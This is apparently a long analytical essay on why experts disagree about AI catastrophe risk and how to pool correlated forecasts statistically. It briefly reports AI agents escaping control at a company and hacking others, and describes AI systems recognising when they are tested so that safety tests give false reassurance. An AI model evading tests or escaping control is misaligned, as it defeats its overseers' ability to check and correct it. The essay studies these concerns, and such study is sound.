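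The concerned participants also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The skeptics thought such arguments were a poor guide to a complicated world.

The study's design makes these differences look neater than they probably are. Choosing people from opposite ends of a range will produce two distinct groups even if most people are in the middle. Because most of the skeptics were superforecasters and none of the concerned group were, a difference in training could also look like a difference in worldview. Both groups were also divided internally on how economic growth above 15% a year would affect the risk. Ten participants said it would increase the danger, eight said it would reduce it and four said it would make no difference.

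A more basic problem is that "worldview" may just be another name for the disagreement. Saying that people expect a slow takeoff because they expect slow change explains little unless they also expect slow change in other areas. One reader of the institute's summary pointed out that nobody had checked whether the concerned group trusts long theoretical arguments on other subjects. If its members trust such arguments only about AI, they may be making an exception for a conclusion they like.

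Another reader suggested that the difference comes from the positions people are defending. A skeptic can point out that no technology has ever wiped out humanity. Someone who thinks AI will be the first has to explain why the future will differ from the past, which takes longer. The same person might argue like a skeptic about another subject. Rosenberg and colleagues say they want to know whether the difference persists in other debates. A good test would be to ask the same people about, say, fusion power and gene editing, then check whether their answers predict their views on AI.

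### Unreliable beliefs or different starting points

Even if one disposition explains the packages, people who have it aren't necessarily irrational. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* discusses Robert Aumann's theorem that perfectly rational people can't knowingly disagree about a probability if they started with the same prior beliefs and each knows that the others are rational. But real people often start with different priors, so a lasting disagreement doesn't prove that anyone has reasoned badly.

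Suppose two people put the risk from AI at 0.1% and 20%. They then see evidence that both consider ten times as likely if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it won't. The first should move to about 1% and the second to about 71%. They responded to the evidence in the same way, but the gap between them grew from about 20 percentage points to about 70. Similarly, the median skeptic's move from 0.1% to 1% after a worrying METR report would be a large change, even though it would leave the skeptics far from the concerned group.

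A disposition does make beliefs unreliable if it would lead people to keep them whatever the evidence showed. It can also mislead people by working well on one kind of question and badly on another. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the near future. In one large project, questions stayed open for an average of 214 days. An event with a 1% chance of happening each year has a 0.6% chance of happening in that time, so predicting that it won't happen is nearly always right. Over the 77 years from 2023 to 2100, the chance that it happens at least once is 54%.

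The concerned participants acknowledged that trusting theoretical arguments also has a poor record, because people have often predicted that a technology would transform society, only for it to turn out relatively unimportant. But Todd found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did, which suggests that expecting continuity has worked badly for predicting the pace of AI. Most of the 2023 project's questions will have answers by the end of 2030, but Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much the more accurate group's record should count when judging the risk by 2100.

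## People whose views break the packages

Some people expect very fast progress but aren't worried about extinction, and others think chatbots are a dead end but are terrified of what will replace them. Hardly anyone would combine answers from opposing camps like this if a single disposition or a close-knit community produced people's answers to every crux. If the argument for such a combination holds up, the evidence doesn't require the usual views to go together. To learn how closely the views in a package are linked, we also have to count the people who hold only some of them.

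### Counting mixed positions

Suppose we split a group at its median timeline and again at its median risk estimate. People with early dates and high risk hold the worried package, people with late dates and low risk hold the relaxed one, and everyone else is mixed. If m is the share of people who are mixed, the correlation between the two either-or answers is:

r = 1 − 2m

In the first section's invented table, 32 of the hundred people were mixed, which gives 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. Half would be mixed if the answers were unrelated, and none would be if everyone's answers fit the package.

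The safety leaders' dates and risk estimates had a correlation of −0.25. If both sets of answers followed bell curves, every hundred leaders would divide roughly like this:

| | Risk above the median | Risk below the median |
|---|---|---|
| AGI before the median date | 29 | 21 |
| AGI after the median date | 21 | 29 |

By this estimate, about 25 of the 59 leaders (42%) are mixed. Counting their actual answers would be better, since many people give round numbers.

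The number of leaders with mixed views depends on the cut-offs. In this table, a leader who gives catastrophe a 20% chance counts as seeing low risk. If 5% or more counted as high risk, all 59 leaders would see high risk, and only those who expect AGI late would be mixed (about a quarter, if "late" means after 2036). Researchers should choose their cut-offs before they see the data and report the results for more than one.

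Views don't always come as a package just because few people have mixed positions. If 90% of a group expect AI early and 90% see high risk, only 18% will hold one view without the other even if the two are unrelated (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In a group split evenly on both questions, the same 18% would mean a correlation of 0.64.

Careless answers also look like mixed positions, because someone close to both cut-offs can be classified differently from one week to the next. So it helps to look at people who have explained why they hold an unusual combination of views.

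### Fast progress without extinction

Franzen (2026), a technology journalist, wrote *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* in response to warnings from inside the AI companies. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, had just put the chance that AI causes human extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Franzen is more worried that some people will use AI to oppress, hurt and kill others.

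He doesn't think progress is slow. Two months later he wrote *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (VentureBeat, 2026), which describes ten days in November when AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and several other major results. He thinks that people still set the research agenda but that a threshold "has clearly been crossed".

Fear of misuse fits well with confidence that people can control AI, because a dictator can only use AI to oppress people if the AI obeys. But whether Franzen belongs in the low-risk column depends on the survey question, because permanent oppression could count as a catastrophe comparable to extinction.

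One objection to Franzen's view is that AI systems have already escaped control. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, recount how AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, reached the internet, and were hacking other companies by July. Someone who agrees with Franzen could answer that the agents did limited damage and that developers can learn from such failures.

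That answer assumes developers can tell whether they have fixed the problem. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, an OpenAI researcher with more than fifteen years in the field doubts that they can. Like Kokotajlo, the researcher worries that AI systems increasingly recognize when they are being tested.

Suppose aligned models pass a safety test 99% of the time and misaligned ones pass it 20% of the time. A pass should move someone who started at even odds to 83% confidence that the model is aligned. If misaligned models learn to recognize the test and pass it 95% of the time, a pass should move that person only to 51%.

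### Doubting language models and expecting doom

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks language models will never become superintelligent, yet his p(doom) is 90%, according to *Interview with Steven Byrnes on Brain-like AGI, Foom & Doom* (Liron and Byrnes, 2025). LeCun has a similar doubt about language models, but his p(doom) is effectively zero.

In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) concludes from the human brain that there is a fairly simple method of learning far more powerful than language models, and that someone will eventually find it. He thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, runs more or less one learning algorithm throughout. The instructions for building a brain fit in a fairly small genome, and evolution had little time to change them after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet humans with this one brain design invented farming, science and rockets.

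Byrnes thinks language models need enormous amounts of computing power and engineering to make up for lacking this method, and that an AI that had it would need little of either. He guesses that one gaming graphics card could train a human-level AI, and that going from a seemingly irrelevant prototype to superintelligence might take 0–30 person-years of work. He estimates that the same step takes millions of person-years in the AI 2027 scenario.

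So his doubts about language models make him more pessimistic. He thinks takeoff would be extremely sharp even if AI did none of the research, and that tens of thousands of groups around the world could build a superintelligence. He also thinks a treaty that monitors large data centers, like the one in *AI 2040*, would help only slightly.

Byrnes also rejects the main argument of the normal-technology camp. Its members expect people to do a lot of work to fit AI to each new job, and many other researchers expect AI to take over that work. Byrnes thinks the work will be unnecessary, because he expects that a future AI won't need a new design for each job, just as a person who takes up industrial design doesn't need a new kind of brain.

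The weakest step in Byrnes's argument is the inference that a simple method would take little time to develop. A reader of *Foom and Doom 1* on the Alignment Forum objected that a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet they took many years of research. Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs are rare in technologies that could make a lot of money. If language models stall, the wait for something better could be long, since neuroscientists have studied the cortex for decades without agreeing on how it works. These objections count more against his rough guess of 5 to 25 years than against his view of the danger.

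Progress in 2026 has also made it harder to think that today's methods are close to their limit. Byrnes had cited the Riemann hypothesis as a problem that stayed unsolved despite a $1 million prize, and AI has now helped to prove it. But his standard for AGI requires an AI to found a company and build it to $1 billion a year in revenue without any human help.

In *My AGI safety research*, published on December 4, Byrnes (2026) says the main danger he is working on is the same as in 2019.

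The OpenAI researcher shares some of his doubts, agreeing that language models need far more data than people do and learn only superficially after training. The researcher used to expect them to become one more limited, harmless technology, but now thinks their power to steer the world could keep growing despite these weaknesses. So two people can agree about what language models lack and both see great danger, but disagree about which systems are dangerous.

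### Gradual change with a catastrophic end

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a catastrophe with no sudden takeoff and no AI rebellion. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, largely because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers.
2. As AI gets better and cheaper, competition pushes companies and governments to replace people. Those that refuse fall behind.
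3. Once institutions need people less, strikes, votes and consumer choices lose much of their force.
4. The losses feed each other. For example, companies that profit from replacing people can spend the money on lobbying for laws that let them replace more.
5. In the end people may have too little influence to protect even their basic needs.

Each AI could follow its instructions throughout. Kulveit and colleagues point to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on taxes from their citizens and tend to be less accountable to them.

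People might not notice the loss at first, because they could be getting richer. Suppose the economy grows a hundredfold while humanity's share of it falls from 100% to 2%. People would be twice as rich but have little say in what the economy does. If machines then bid up the price of land and energy tenfold, people could buy only a fifth as much of either as they could before the economy grew.

David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that there was a 70–80% chance of losing much of what humanity values by 2100. He gave that figure before the rapid progress of 2026, so it may no longer be his estimate. It also covers more than gradual disempowerment, because he thought the most likely future was one where that process gets partway before alignment fails or AI takes over much faster.

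The best objection is in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*. If AI does all the work, wages disappear, but the income still goes to the people who own the companies and machines. If alignment is solved, the heads of governments and AI companies would also have truthful AI advisers. They would see the danger coming, and there would be few enough of them to agree on a way to stop it. That would leave a handful of people with enormous power, which is bad but different from everyone losing control. The post guesses that everyone losing control after alignment is solved is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misalignment.

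Duvenaud replies that owning everything hasn't always been enough. The English aristocracy owned the land, had political connections and could see the Industrial Revolution happening, but mostly missed out on the new wealth. He admits he has no "slam-dunk" account of how human owners would lose their share.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario includes only feedback loops that make matters worse and leaves out people organizing against losing their jobs or votes. The prospect of such resistance doesn't entirely reassure him, because he thinks the mere expectation of advanced AI could cause serious social conflict before the technology arrives.

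Even if Duvenaud's probability is much too high, the scenario weakens the usual argument that slow change is safer. A slow takeoff gives people more time, but that helps only if they still have the power and the motive to use it.

### Transformative AI without superintelligence at the center

In November 2026, Kapoor and colleagues argued that AI will transform society only as fast as organizations can change. They contrast this view with the view that superintelligence will remove every obstacle, and with the view that technology should be made to fit existing institutions. They call their own combination of views the "missing quadrant" because they consider it rare, and they are starting a research organization, STABL, to work on it.

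Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as their main example. Suppose a new drug takes 12 years, four for discovery and eight for clinical trials. An AI that made discovery instant would cut the total to eight years. Skeptics usually stop after showing that trials are the bottleneck, but Kapoor and colleagues want to ask next whether trials could be faster. Halving the trials as well would cut the total to four years.

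Kapoor and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that AI will improve itself, which skeptics often dismiss. They plan to test regularly whether AI agents can do open-ended research. In the first test, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers. If later agents succeed, they could shorten their timelines but keep most of their policy advice, because they already want society to prepare for widely available, highly capable AI.

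Neely (2026), a consultant, mostly agrees with Kapoor and colleagues. In *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, Neely raises the objection that redesigning an organization quickly may break controls it later wishes it had kept, and answers that AI tools will arrive whether or not organizations redesign themselves.

Byrnes's view is a bigger problem for Kapoor and colleagues. Approval rules and professional habits slow down a tool that people have to install and learn to use, but they would do much less to slow an AI that can teach itself any job and doesn't wait for permission. Kapoor and colleagues are therefore making an assumption about what kind of AI companies will build, and the evidence about hospitals and regulators can't show whether that assumption is correct.

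### Does independence make someone more reliable?

A mixed position is good evidence that someone isn't just following a camp. Suppose half the people in a field copy one of two opposite packages of answers to four yes/no questions, while the rest answer each question independently and are equally likely to say yes or no. Two of the 16 possible sets of answers are packages, so one in eight independent people will match a package by chance. Anyone with a mixed set must be independent, while someone who holds a package has an 11% chance of being independent.

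But independent people aren't necessarily more accurate. In Hedden's model, followers are, on average, right as often as independent thinkers. Someone who answered those four questions by coin toss would also have a mixed set of answers seven times out of eight.

People can also be rewarded for standing apart. A writer who disagrees with everyone is easy to remember, and Kapoor and colleagues now have an organization whose identity depends on occupying the gap between two other camps. This gives them some of the same incentives as a camp's members, though it doesn't make them wrong.

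Someone who disagrees with today's camps may still belong to an older one. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to lead smoothly to superintelligence, so his disagreement looks very independent. But he says his view is close to one that was common a decade or two ago, and that Yudkowsky in particular argued for. He may have been right to keep it, but he didn't come up with the combination of beliefs on his own.

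Nobody seems to have published forecasting scores for people with mixed views on AI risk. Todd's comparison suggests that being close to the technology helps people forecast, but it grouped them by job, not by how independent their views were.

LEAP's researchers could test this properly by using panelists' long-range answers to measure how far each person is from the nearest package, then checking whether that distance predicts accuracy on questions that already have answers. With 339 experts, a correlation near zero would have a margin of error of about ±0.11. The two sets of questions would have to be different, because otherwise a panelist who got an easy question badly wrong would look both inaccurate and far from every package.

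### Why mixed positions get less attention

Journalists often present the debate as a contest between two sides. Prospect magazine, for instance, introduced Narayanan and Kapoor's work "against the backdrop of AI prophets like Kokotajlo". Byrnes has no obvious place on either side, because he agrees with the skeptics about language models but is more pessimistic than most of the prophets.

Political coalitions also have reasons to discourage mixed views. Bender and Muldowney (2026), in *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"*, call it an "untenable middle ground" to recognize the technology's harms while leaving room for responsible use. They are writing about using AI products, not about extinction, but someone who hears this from allies may not admit to thinking that AI is both harmful and very capable. Transformer reports that much of the political left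 has settled on hating, mocking and ignoring AI, which makes it hard to argue from the left that AI is powerful enough to be dangerous.

A coalition can also take up only half of a mixed position. Byrnes complains that campaigners for a pause concentrate on language models. Researchers trying to replace language models with something more powerful can then say that they dislike language models too and present their own work as the safe alternative, though Byrnes considers that work the most dangerous of all.

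Even well-known people get stereotyped. *Modern LLMs Don't Know What Yudkowsky and Soares Think of Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) asked leading AI models whether the two men think current AI systems deserve moral concern. Most answers said they dismiss the idea and care only about the danger to people. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered that both take the question seriously. Field's survey had already found that views on AI welfare barely correlate with other beliefs about AI, so someone's camp is a poor guide to their views on it.

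Mixed positions aren't completely excluded. Kulveit and colleagues also published their argument at the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences. But when Mowshowitz welcomed the argument in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, he wrote that he had been trying to make a similar case for a while "with little success".

Typologies and surveys can hide these views even from researchers looking for them. Someone who accepts Kulveit's argument might expect a slow takeoff and solvable alignment, and a table based on the four cruxes would put that person among the optimists. Survey answers also depend on how the risk question is worded. The same person could give a high probability of permanent human disempowerment but a low probability of catastrophes caused by people's inability to control AI, because in Kulveit's scenario each AI may be doing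 what its user asked.

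## Combining opinions that are not independent

A government deciding how much to spend on AI safety may want one estimate of the risk, even if experts disagree. It could ask many experts and average their answers. This works well when their mistakes are unrelated, because some guess too high, others too low, and the errors largely cancel. But experts who have read the same papers and trust the same colleagues may all be wrong in the same direction, and averaging can't remove an error they all share.

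### The effective number of opinions

Suppose each of n experts gives an estimate whose error is zero on average and has variance σ², and the errors of any two experts correlate at ρ. The error of the average is the sum of the n errors divided by n, so its variance is the variance of the sum divided by n². The variance of the sum has n terms of σ², one for each expert, and n(n − 1) terms of ρσ², one for each expert paired with each of the others. Therefore:

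variance of the average = σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n

If the errors were unrelated, the average of k opinions would have a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two expressions equal and solving for k gives the number of independent opinions that would be as informative as the n correlated ones:

effective number of opinions = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With a ρ of 0.3, the 59 safety leaders count as 59/18.4, or about 3.2, independent opinions, and LEAP's 339 experts count as about 3.3. The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, however many people answer.

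| ρ | 10 experts | 59 experts | 339 experts | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 59 | 339 | None |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

So 280 more experts of the same kind add only about 0.1 independent opinions to the 3.2 that the original 59 provide. One equally good forecaster whose errors are unrelated to theirs would add a whole opinion, raising the total to 4.2. To get that benefit, we would have to give the newcomer about 24% of the weight, but a simple average of all 60 people would give them less than 2%.

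### Correlated errors are not correlated beliefs

The correlations in earlier sections compare answers to two questions across many people, while ρ compares two people's errors across many questions. If one forecaster's predictions of AI's scores on a series of tests are always 10 points lower than another's, the two never agree, but their errors correlate perfectly because any surprise in the results changes both errors by the same amount. Two good weather forecasters make very similar forecasts because both follow the weather, but their small errors may be unrelated.

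For the same reason, we can't estimate ρ from the spread of experts' answers. A shared mistake that raises everyone's estimate by 15 points doesn't change the spread. The safety leaders' risk estimates averaged 34%, with a standard deviation of 24 points. The standard error of that average is about 3 points if their errors are unrelated, but about 16 points if ρ is 0.3, even though the survey answers are the same in both cases.

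Nobody can measure ρ directly for an AI catastrophe. That would require comparing the same people's errors on many similar questions with known answers, and this question will have at most one outcome. Even reaching 2100 safely wouldn't show whether 1% or 20% had been the better estimate, since someone who said 20% also thought survival was likely.

We therefore have to assume a value based on evidence from other subjects. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people in a forecasting crowd. The value could easily be higher for AI catastrophe, because there is no feedback to correct shared mistakes and many experts rely on the same few arguments.

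### Mean, median and geometric mean

How we combine the answers also matters. Suppose ten people estimate the risk of catastrophe. Six belong to a relaxed camp and say 1%, and four belong to a worried camp and say 50%.

The mean is 20.6% and the median is 1%. The third common method is the geometric mean of odds. We turn each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 1% becomes 1/99 and 50% becomes 1. We then multiply the ten odds, take the tenth root and convert the result back to a probability, which gives 6.0%.

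| Method | 6 relaxed, 4 worried | 5 of each | 4 relaxed, 6 worried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 20.6% | 25.5% | 30.4% |
| Median | 1% | 25.5% | 50% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.0% | 9.1% | 13.7% |

The median is popular because one extreme answer barely affects it. But when people form two camps, the median mostly shows which camp is bigger. Here, replacing two people moves it from 1% to 50%.

The median probabilities for a set of scenarios also don't always add up to 100%. If three people each give 80% to a different scenario and 10% to each of the other two, the median for each scenario is 10%, and the medians total only 30%. Murphy and colleagues therefore report LEAP's scenario forecasts as means.

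The mean makes sense if one of the ten people has the right probability and we have no idea who. The geometric mean makes more sense if all ten are making noisy estimates of the same quantity, with errors that multiply the odds. It also handles new evidence more consistently. If everyone sees evidence that multiplies their odds of catastrophe by ten, the pooled odds also rise tenfold, taking the estimate from 6% to 39%. With the mean, the result depends on the order of the steps. Updating each person's estimate and then averaging gives 42%, but averaging first and then updating gives 72%.

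The geometric mean's weakness is that it is very sensitive to tiny probabilities. If one of the six relaxed people said one in a billion instead of 1%, the geometric mean would fall from 6.0% to 1.2%, while the arithmetic mean would barely change. A single answer of 0% would make the geometric mean zero, and some AI researchers do give that answer.

When the disagreement is between camps, the mean seems the better starting point. The camps disagree about basic questions, such as how far AI can exceed human ability, and the truth may well be close to one camp's view rather than between them.

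### Averaging people or averaging camps

Averaging individual opinions gives larger camps more weight, which is reasonable if each member has looked at separate evidence. If a camp's members mostly repeat a shared view, it is reasonable to average camps instead, counting each as one opinion. Hedden advises putting about 50% on each of two clusters' disputed answers, which amounts to averaging camps.

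We can extend the formula to compare two ways of averaging. Suppose 90 people belong to one camp and 10 to another, and errors correlate at 0.5 within a camp but only 0.1 between camps. An average of all 100 people is worth 2.3 independent opinions. Averaging within each camp first, then averaging the two results, is worth 3.2. The second method is better because it gives less weight to the large camp's shared error.

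This calculation assumes that members of both camps are equally accurate. If the small camp consists of ten people who know little about AI, giving it half the weight is a mistake. The result also depends on what counts as a camp. In the ten-person example, averaging the camps' means gives 25.5%. If the worried camp split in two over policy and we counted each half separately, the result would rise to 33.7% without anyone changing their estimate. The average might also leave out people like Byrnes, who fit neither camp.

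### The 2022 tournament

The largest attempt to bring two groups' estimates together was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of a global catastrophe and a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%. These figures cover all causes and predate ChatGPT, so they are useful mainly as history.

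The groups were closest on nuclear war and furthest apart on AI when measured in percentage points, but in relative terms they were far apart on nuclear war too. The experts put the chance of extinction from nuclear war at 0.55%, more than seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%.

People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pandemics and nuclear weapons. So someone's alarm about AI may partly reflect a general tendency to give high numbers, an error they would share with others who have the same tendency. But some dangers are linked. For example, AI might help people make biological weapons.

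Few participants changed their minds, even though the institute offered money for persuading others. In the online discussion, some blamed the format. One had spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast and often waited more than a week for feedback, and had forgotten the details by then. Another wondered whether strong team identities had made people stubborn. The dropout rate was 51% among the experts and 19% among the superforecasters, so the experts who finished may not have been typical even of those who signed up. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, which is another reason to expect the experts to share some errors.

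More agreement wouldn't necessarily have produced a better estimate. Suppose discussion raises ρ among ten people from 0.1 to 0.5, which reduces their effective number of opinions from 5.3 to 1.8. Their average then becomes more accurate only if discussion also cuts the variance of each person's error by at least 65%.

### LEAP's figures for 2026

The best current figures come from LEAP's ninth wave, in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI is to directly cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years.

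| Median expert's estimate | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AI progress to 2030 is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| If AI progress to 2030 is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

We can roughly estimate an overall figure, which the published summary doesn't give. In February, the median LEAP expert gave rapid progress a 20% chance. If the other 80% all went to slow progress, the overall risk by 2100 would be 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Some of that 80% belongs to moderate progress, which is presumably more dangerous than slow progress, so the figure should be somewhat higher. The estimate combines medians from different surveys, so it may not match any real person's view.

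These figures also aren't estimates of p(doom), because humanity might recover from a disaster that killed a billion people, and it might be permanently disempowered without anyone dying.

The experts thought AI would account for about two-thirds of the risk of a catastrophe on this scale if progress is rapid, but about 30% if it is slow. Some forecasters wrote that AI was becoming so involved in every kind of danger that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others thought dangers such as war could cause a catastrophe without AI. Two people could therefore expect the same events but give different figures for "AI risk".

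### Can track records set the weights?

Instead of weighting every person or every camp equally, we could give more weight to people who have forecast well. By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was only 0.18 standard deviations, which isn't statistically significant.

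Both groups did much better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation compared with individuals, so averaging helps, at least on short-range questions.

The overall tie hides large differences between subjects. Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the superforecasters did so by more.

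| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups were too optimistic about climate technology, the experts more so. For example, the experts expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million.

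How much more we should trust the experts about AI progress depends on whether the four results are separate pieces of evidence. If they are, we can multiply the ratios of the two groups' probabilities, which favors the experts by about 65 to 1. If all four reflect a single surprise, that AI improved faster than expected, the averages favor the experts by only about 2.5 to 1. Someone who began by trusting both groups equally would now put 98% of the weight on the experts in the first case and 72% in the second. The second case is probably closer to the truth, because the same few models improved on all four tests.

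Experts have kept underestimating AI since then. In late 2025 LEAP's median expert expected AI to score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that an OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader noted that a score of 33% meant solving five of 15 problems, so the jump was less dramatic than it looks in percentages.

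We can't tell from this whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. In the tournament, the correlations between short-range accuracy and estimates of long-run risk were all close to zero. There could still be a modest link, because the margin of error with 169 people would be about ±0.15 and a score based on 38 questions is a noisy measure of skill. But weighting participants by accuracy would have changed the combined risk estimate very little.

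Track records may be more useful for timelines. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores for 2025. The actual scores are therefore a partial test of their timelines, because some people with long timelines also expect high scores but think such scores are weak evidence of how close human-level AI is.

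### The Millennium Prize forecast

A newer check comes from mathematics. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked experts how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which each carry a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. In LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the median expert gave a 10% chance by the end of 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. A quarter of the experts gave 30% or less even for 2040.

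Within a year, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on September 8, presented a proof by an internal AI system that the equations for fluid motion can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported the result the same day. In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, describes a computer-checkable proof of 17 million lines, which independent mathematicians verified with several programs.

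The question's wording complicates the scoring of what looks like a clear case of underestimating AI. The question requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he took this to mean formal recognition, which requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. He therefore gave a probability of only 2% for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040.

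On Mayland's reading, the answer for 2027 will be no, because even a proof published in September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated December 4, the Clay Mathematics Institute calls the announcement of the Riemann proof a moment of "enormous historic significance" and expects that reaching a rigorous human understanding of the proof will be arduous. On a looser reading, such a statement might almost be enough for a yes.

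If the answer is no, Mayland's 2% forecast scores better than the median expert's 10%, with a squared error of 0.0004 against 0.01. If the answer is yes, the expert's forecast scores better, with 0.81 against 0.96. Which forecast scores better therefore depends on how someone interprets the rules, so weights based on this question would partly reward forecasters for reading the rules closely. That is a real forecasting skill, but it has little to do with judging the danger from AI.

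The panel's written reasons also show how errors become correlated. Many people with high forecasts cited a January 2025 remark by Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems. Mayland called it the biggest influence on his forecast. If 50 panelists raised their estimates because of one interview, they were largely reporting one opinion. That opinion turned out to be a good one, although OpenAI published first. Among people with low forecasts, some doubted that current AI could produce deep new ideas, while others were thinking of the two-year wait. An average treats both kinds of low forecast as the same evidence about AI.

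Murphy and colleagues had earlier forecasting scores for some members of the public, and the less accurate forecasters tended to expect faster progress on the Millennium problems. Although the relationship was weak, giving more weight to the better forecasters would have moved the public's estimate away from what AI went on to do.

### Language models as extra opinions

Researchers can easily collect hundreds more estimates from language models. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 models the general question about extinction or disempowerment from the survey of AI researchers. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. When AI researchers answered the same question in 2023, the middle 90% of their answers ranged from 0% to 70%.

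If the models were independent, their average would have a margin of error of only about ±0.6 points. But Kauk warns that their judgments aren't independent. Their training data may have included both the question and its published results, and 18% of their explanations referred to sources such as surveys, experts or forecasters. Counting the models' answers alongside the researchers' own would partly count the researchers twice.

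More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, rising from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. This could be because more capable models identify more dangers, or because they have learned more from what worried people write.

Spiro tested how much models' errors overlap, using 568 forecasting questions with known answers and three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Their errors correlated at 0.77 on average. By the formula, three models count as 3/(1 + 2 × 0.77), or about 1.2 independent opinions, and 241 would count as about 1.3. These three models are now old, and newer ones may differ.

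The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models' reasoning has in common, because Spiro defines an error as the forecast minus the outcome, scored as 1 or 0. Suppose two models independently forecast the chance of heads for a series of coin tosses, and their answers vary around 50% with a standard deviation of 10 points. Both will be about 50 points too low when the coin lands heads and about 50 points too high when it lands tails. Their errors would therefore correlate at 0.96, even though their forecasts were independent.

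Spiro's figures allow a rough correction for error that no forecaster could have avoided. A crowd of human forecasters had an average squared error of 0.084 on the same questions, compared with 0.161 to 0.183 for the models. Even if all of the crowd's error was unavoidable, the models' remaining errors would still correlate at about 0.5, so three models would count as about 1.5 opinions.

The models also overestimated the probability of events by 7 to 14 percentage points on average. The formula doesn't account for this bias because it applies only to errors that average zero. Asking more models with the same bias doesn't reduce it.

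If experts increasingly consult the same models, their errors could become more correlated too. Spiro found no clear sign of this in human forecasts made just after ChatGPT's release, but the study had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting an effect of the size it measured.

### A procedure for reporting a combined estimate

1. Give each camp's estimate and size separately, and say how you assigned people to camps.
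2. State the value of ρ you assume within each camp and how many independent opinions that leaves. Try at least one lower and one higher value.
3. Combine the camps using more than one method and more than one set of weights.
4. Report the range, and say which choices affect it most.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 project, for example, the median was 0.12% among the 11 skeptics and 20% among the 11 concerned participants. Each group counts as 5.5 independent opinions if ρ is 0.1 and 1.8 if ρ is 0.5.

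| Weight on each camp | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 75% skeptics, 25% concerned | 5.1% | 0.5% |
| 50% each | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 25% skeptics, 75% concerned | 15.0% | 6.2% |

The combined estimate runs from 0.5% to 15%, although every cell uses the same two medians. Recruiting more skeptics and more concerned people would hardly narrow that range, because the spread comes from the choice of weights and method. A government that would pay for a safeguard even at a risk of 0.5% can go ahead without settling those choices. One that would pay at 10% but not at 2% has to decide how far to trust each camp, and it should publish the weights it used.
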